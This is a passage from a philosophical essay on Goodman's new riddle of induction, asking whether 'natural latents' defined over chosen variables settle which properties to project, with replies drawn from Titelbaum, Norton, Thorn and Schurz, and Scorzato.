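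A commenter objected that this only moves the problem from the choice of objects to the choice of properties. There are almost infinitely many properties we could measure, and we know to look at fur and barking because we already understand what dogs are like.

Wentworth's reply separates two issues. One is circularity, since we define dogs by their typical properties and find those properties by looking at dogs. Standard clustering methods have the same circularity. They assign each animal to the nearest cluster, recalculate each cluster's typical properties, and repeat until nothing changes. The two steps act like two equations in two unknowns, which usually have only a few solutions. The other issue is the choice of axes. Wentworth concedes that this choice is still free, but he expects the stability of the clusters to deal with it.

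A grue-like set of properties shows why that is difficult. Suppose we sort dogs and cats by many properties, each with a dog-like value and a cat-like value. We can then define a twisted version of each property that has the same value as the original for animals born before t and the opposite value for animals born later.

| Animal | Ordinary properties | Twisted properties |
|---|---|---|
| Dog born before t | Dog-like | Dog-like |
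| Cat born before t | Cat-like | Cat-like |
| Dog born later | Dog-like | Cat-like |
| Cat born later | Cat-like | Dog-like |

If we measure any selection of ordinary properties, we find a cluster of dogs and a cluster of cats. If we measure any selection of twisted properties, we find one cluster of early dogs and late cats and another of early cats and late dogs. If we measure equal numbers of each kind, the animals fall into four clusters. So each pair of categories appears under any selection of its own kind of property, but not under every selection that mixes the two kinds.

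Whether "dog" survives most choices of properties therefore depends on which properties we count. People's lists include fur and barking, but hardly ever twisted barking. "Dog" is very stable on such lists, but it would have no advantage on a list with a twisted version of every property.

### Transforming every choice of parts together

The same problem arises for any family of choices. Suppose we apply the same probability-preserving permutation to every variable in the family. Each choice of parts then has a transformed counterpart with exactly the same errors. If a thousand choices agree on one latent, their counterparts agree on the transformed latent.

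We can see this in the card game if four players draw instead of two. The pack is red or black, and each player draws one of its two suits, so there are 32 equally likely deals. We can divide the players into two or more groups in 14 ways, such as two pairs or four separate players, and the pack's colour is an exact natural latent for all 14.

Now suppose we relabel the suits. If an odd number of players drew a heart or a spade, we swap hearts with spades and diamonds with clubs. If the number is even, we change nothing. For example, "heart, diamond, diamond, diamond" becomes "spade, club, club, club". This rule maps the 32 deals one-to-one onto themselves, so the new suits have the same joint distribution as the real ones. The colour of the new suits is an exact natural latent for all 14 ways of grouping them. But even three players who compared their real cards could not work out this colour,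 because it also depends on the fourth card.

Stability is therefore no reason to prefer the real suits to the new ones, but it does rule out mixing them, because one player's real suit and another player's new suit share no information. A small error about where the parts begin and end leaves the latent intact, but replacing some of the variables with ones from another family can destroy it.

Stability also excludes latents that depend on a specially constructed pair of variables, such as whether the number of bleen stones found on Tuesdays is odd. If we divide the stones into ordinary batches, each with some Tuesday finds of uncertain colour, we usually can't tell from any one batch whether that number is odd. It is therefore no longer a latent when we choose other parts from the ordinary family.

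Stability helps two people who already share a family because it relaxes the first premise of the translation theorem. Alice could divide 1,000 coin flips into the first 500 and the last 500, while Bob divides them into odd-numbered and even-numbered flips. Their observables differ, but both find the coin's bias, so they can translate approximately without agreeing on exact boundaries.

The family itself needs a justification other than the stability test, and in practice there are good ones. For magnets and gases, the justification comes from the layout of space. For the coin, it comes from treating each flip as a unit, and for dogs, it comes from a list of properties that people already find worth measuring.

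Even if everyone accepts the ordinary family, stability doesn't settle Goodman's question. We can compare the ordinary coin with a second coin whose chance of heads is p for the first 500 flips and 1 − p for the rest. Like P and P′, the two are relabellings of each other, so p is an equally good latent for both coins under each of the roughly 10²⁹⁹ ways to divide the numbered flips into two batches. But if 350 of the first 500 flips are heads, we should expect about 70% heads in the next 500 from the ordinary coin and about 30% from the second.

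## What is gained when the arbitrary choice moves from predicates to variables

Goodman asked which predicates to project. The natural latents approach replaces his question with two others, about which variables to use and what probabilities to assign to them. Whether this is progress depends on what kind of answer to Goodman is possible, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Evidence without favoured properties

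On the strictest view, no answer can rely on evidence alone. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that these four claims can't all be true:

1. Evidence sometimes objectively favours one hypothesis over another without logically settling the matter.
2. People can sometimes tell that it does.
3. They can tell only if they know which properties deserve special treatment.
4. Which properties deserve it is an empirical question, which people have to answer from their evidence.

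To find out which properties are special, people would have to know what their evidence favours, which they couldn't know without already knowing which properties are special.

The third claim rests on Titelbaum's theorem that no rule for comparing evidential support is both substantive and neutral. Such a rule determines whether some evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is substantive if the evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis under the rule when the evidence and hypotheses are logically independent. It is neutral if it treats all predicates alike. Under a neutral rule, the evidence can't favour either hypothesis if swapping some predicates would turn each hypothesis into the other and leave the evidence unchanged.

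For example, suppose an early emerald is green, and we wonder whether a late one is green, blue, red or yellow. Let F mean "the late emerald is green or red" and G mean "the late emerald is blue or red".

| Late stone | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Green | True | False |
| Blue | False | True |
| Red | True | True |
| Yellow | False | False |

In this language, "green" is "F and not G", and "blue" is "G and not F". Swapping F and G exchanges the two hypotheses but doesn't change the report about the early stone, so a neutral rule can't favour green over blue. Titelbaum's proof shows how to build such a language for any logically independent evidence and hypotheses, and for many others, including this pair. The construction sometimes requires adding properties to divide the possibilities more finely.

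F and G are also two-valued variables that together describe the late stone's colour. The proof treats the whole system as one object, lists its possible states, and chooses new yes-or-no variables so that each combination of values picks out one state. This amounts to choosing a factorization, so the theorem applies to variables as well as predicates. No substantive rule can treat the variables in every such factorization as interchangeable.

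A list of natural properties helps only if we can learn what is on it. If we read the list off the simplest theory or the best explanation, the theorem still applies, because the whole procedure takes evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict. If the procedure is substantive, it favoured some properties before it received any evidence. The same would be true of a procedure that learned its observables from data, found a natural latent over them, and used that latent to make predictions.

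Perhaps we could adjust the list and our judgements about evidence until they fit each other. Wentworth gave a similar reply about dogs, comparing finding a category and its typical properties to solving two equations in two unknowns. Titelbaum replies that if the result depends on the list we start with, that list is an extra ingredient, and that if every starting list leads to the same correct result, the adjustment process must favour some properties. When we cluster animals, the result does depend on the starting list. Ordinary properties give dogs and cats, while twisted ones put early dogs with late cats.

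Externalists in epistemology have a stronger reply. They reject the second claim, holding that evidence can favour green because green really is special, and that people who project it reason well even if they can't tell that they do. Titelbaum admits he has no conclusive argument against this, but thinks it misdescribes the history of science. The Copernicans had serious misconceptions about the basic categories of astronomy, yet they could tell that the evidence favoured their theory over Ptolemy's. Others reject the fourth claim and hold that we can recognize special properties without evidence. But for centuries, Aristotle's followers found it natural that objects move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it, a rule much like grue except that it changes at a place instead of a date.

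Titelbaum rejects the first claim, holding that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to something further about the reasoner, such as prior probabilities or a preferred language. Natural latents fit this view well, because the theory explicitly uses two such inputs from the agent. The predictive distribution determines what to expect of the next emerald, and the observables determine which categories count as natural. Given both, the result is objective. If Titelbaum is right, every theory needs some input of this kind, so needing one is not a special defect of natural latents.

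### Redescribing everything, or only the variables

In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, Norton (2006) finds Goodman's symmetry less threatening. Goodman's argument requires every fact about green to have an exact counterpart about grue. If every fact does have one, the two descriptions probably state the same facts in different words, and there is no real choice to make between them. If some fact has no counterpart, a method of induction can use that difference.

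An example from physics shows what complete symmetry would involve. Suppose that at time t every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light and Planck's constant keep their values and, gravity aside, we could not detect the change using any law of physics. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz now reflects it at 275, which used to be infrared, but every clock and prism has changed to match. Norton concludes that the expanded and unexpanded worlds are one world described in different units. Anyone who insists that they differ must believe in a difference that cannot be stated in either description.

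Norton responds to the objection that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" contradict each other by arguing that they do so only within a single description of the world. Under complete symmetry, each sentence belongs to a different total description, and they conflict no more than measurements of 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres do.

We can apply this to the distributions P and P′, under which all the emeralds match in colour or in grueness respectively. P′ assigns the same probabilities in terms of grueness as P does in terms of colour. If we also translated the cameras, the clocks and the rest of science, Alice and Bob might merely be using different words. But they mean the same thing by "green" and would bet differently on what a camera will show after t, so their disagreement is real. Mediation and redundancy don't reflect it, because they depend only on entropies. Norton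 says much the same of the simple rule of induction, which Goodman's argument does defeat.

Another of Norton's examples helps to identify what is missing. In it, every emerald is a carved left hand, a carved right hand or a perfect sphere, and each exists alone in a separate space with no path to any other. We can call a carved hand right-handed, but there is no fact about whether hands in different spaces have the same handedness. "All the emeralds are right-handed" and its grue-like rival therefore state the same fact, that no emerald is a sphere.

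Relabelling treats observables like these isolated carvings. It renames the values of each part separately, as if nothing determined whether an early colour and a late colour were the same. In our world we can compare parts by carrying a glove from one carving to another, or by keeping a colour sample until after t. To distinguish P from P′, a theory of natural latents would need a way of matching values across parts as a further input. We could then require the same function to recover the latent from every part. P meets this requirement if we match values by colour, but P′ meets it instead if we match them by grueness, so the choice of matching would need its own justification.

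If we change only the variables, replacing the second of two coins with "match" and keeping the probability of every state, nobody's predictions change, but the natural latents may. For two separate fair coins, the new pair has the same joint distribution as the old. If those probabilities were all the facts, Norton's argument would imply that no theory should rank either pair above the other. For the leaning coins, the variables share information in only one of the pairs. We may use that difference to choose a pair, but it doesn't determine whether we should prefer shared information or independence.

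Norton's position is weakest on how we learn the facts that break the symmetry. Gems of one type generally have the same colour but not the same grueness, and people learned this by induction, so Titelbaum's circle may arise again. Norton accepts that the question leads to further inductions in chemistry and gemology, but regards this as the old problem of induction. In his view, every induction depends on local facts, and there is no universal rule. The choice of observables would then also need a local justification, such as the layout of space for a magnet.

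### Whether being observed makes a difference

A third approach is to fault grue for depending on observation. An emerald is green whether or not anyone digs it up, but whether it is grue depends on when someone examines it.

In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) used simulations to test the effect of this dependence. They gave a property G to some of a population of 10,000 objects and drew a random sample of 100. On average, the share of G in the sample was within 0.04 of its share in the population, however common G was. They then defined G* as true of sampled objects that are G and unsampled objects that are not. If the whole population is G, every sampled object is G* but only 1% of the population is, so the error is 0.99. Projecting G* worked well only when about half the objects were G.

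The program picked the objects with property G at random, so they had nothing else in common. Thorn and Schurz conclude that a property need not be natural to be projectible. Their ideal conditions are random sampling and "domain stability", which roughly means that drawing a different sample would not have changed any object's intrinsic properties. But naturalness helps when samples are small. In further simulations with small samples, properties that matched clusters of similar objects gave more reliable predictions.

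Even under ideal conditions, some intrinsic properties are absurd to project. If every emerald has a unique mass, we can define a predicate true of anything that is blue or has one of the exact masses in our sample. Thorn and Schurz therefore add a rule against projecting a predicate that we apply on the basis of another predicate we already know is less common outside the sample.

Their result weakens the connection between good categories and good predictions. Suppose we don't know in advance what share of a huge population belongs to some arbitrary list, and we draw two large random batches and count the listed objects in each. The counts are nearly independent given the share, and either one gives a good estimate of it. The share is therefore as much an approximate natural latent as the bias of Carol's coin, although the list marks no real category.

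Mediation and redundancy don't involve sampling, but we can also express the missing condition in terms of mutual information. Neth requires green to be observation-independent, which means that the set of green stones shares no information with the order in which the stones are examined. Suppose someone examines four stones in random order, and t falls after the second is examined.

| Distribution | Information the order shares with which stones are green | Information the order shares with which stones are grue |
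|---|---|---|
| P | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| P′ | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

Under P′, the green stones are either the two early ones or the two late ones. Without the order, all six pairs are equally likely to be green. The order reduces them to two, so it provides log₂ 3 bits of information about which stones are green. The condition therefore separates two distributions that mediation and redundancy don't distinguish. It has to be a separate requirement rather than another observable. If we added the order as an observable under P, only a constant could be worked out both from the order alone and from a stone's colour alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the colours match.

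The table also shows the main objection, which is that the condition favours P if we state it for green and P′ if we state it for grue. Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that if their program had chosen the G* objects independently of the sample, G* would have been the reliable property. They reply that being green is intrinsic, meaning that it depends on the stone itself and not on its relations to other things. Someone who thinks that grue is intrinsic disagrees with us about a fact, and common sense and science support the view that green is the intrinsic property. They don't try to convince a sceptic about induction in general.

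Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst raise a related objection, that a grue user can insist that a green emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021) answers it in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*. If the grue user means what we mean by "would have been", this is a claim about how the world works, and our overall scientific theory counts against it. The grue user might instead agree with us about the world but count a situation in which the stone is blue as more similar to the actual one. In that case, Warren argues, the grue user means something different by "would" and no longer disagrees with us.

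These replies are persuasive if we may rely on accepted science, but they use information that a joint distribution over observables doesn't contain. For natural latents, the sampling view implies that we need to know how the parts would have behaved if we had observed them differently.

### Tying the variables to instruments

Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* begins with a more extreme trick than grue. We can write any theory as Ξ = 0 if we define Ξ suitably, so a short formula is no sign of a simple theory. Scorzato argues that we must judge simplicity together with what we can measure directly. A single direct measurement should give a central value and an unbroken range of error. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 degrees, but it can't give "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1" as a single reading.

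Grue fails this test near t. Suppose we measure a newly found emerald's colour and record the time with a slightly inaccurate clock. The result covers one connected range of wavelengths and times. When we translate it into grue and bleen, the range splits in two, because the part before t becomes grue and the part after t becomes bleen. We can still measure grueness with a colour meter and a clock, but only indirectly. To treat this measurement as direct, we must accept a larger range of error that covers both pieces, which makes the theory less accurate.

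On this account, a theory's complexity is the length of its shortest formulation among those that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The all-grue theory fits the early emeralds as well as the all-green theory does, but it is more complex because it needs an extra definition to connect grueness to the direct measurements.

A critic could object that the test assumes our usual instruments. Thorn and Schurz imagine Tamara, who doesn't know the date and whose sensor shows only whether an object is grue. She gets a clear reading of grueness but can't tell whether the object is green or blue. Scorzato accepts that the line between direct and indirect measurements is largely conventional, but replies that the available measurements still limit us, because building a new instrument and collecting measurements with it takes work that defining a new predicate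 does not.

On this view, the observables for natural latents would be quantities that we can measure directly. This would favour colour and time over grueness and time, but it wouldn't settle which variables to use for two particles on a line. Rotating the axes turns an unbroken range of positions into an unbroken range of centres of mass and separations, so the view allows both descriptions. It also allows many smooth redefinitions, because a smooth change is almost linear across a small range of error.

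Scorzato's measure of complexity doesn't help us choose between such descriptions either, because it gives all equivalent formulations of a theory the same score. It could give us a reason to prefer P to P′, which mediation and redundancy cannot, but not a reason to describe the particles by their positions.

### Counting the concepts that remain

The card game shows how much freedom the two conditions remove. Each player draws one of four suits, and eight deals are possible. We can sort the eight deals into categories in 4,140 ways, and each way is a candidate concept before we choose any variables.

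| Observables we allow | Sortings that can be exact natural latents |
|---|---|
| The two players' suits | 1 |
| Any permuted suits with the same joint distribution | 35 |
| Any two variables, even if one repeats information in the other | 4,140 |

With the real suits as observables, only the colour of the pack qualifies. If we allow permuted suits, all 35 divisions of the deals into two groups of four qualify. If we allow any two variables, every sorting qualifies, because we can pair the whole deal with any function of it.

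The gain is that a single choice of parts, together with the probabilities, settles which concept is natural, whereas for Goodman every new predicate raises the question of projectibility again. Once two people agree on the parts and the probabilities, neither can change the natural latent by inventing a new word for the values of a part. The gain doesn't depend on having fewer options, since eight states have 256 yes-or-no predicates but 1,681 factorizations. How to divide the state into parts and what probabilities to assign remain open.
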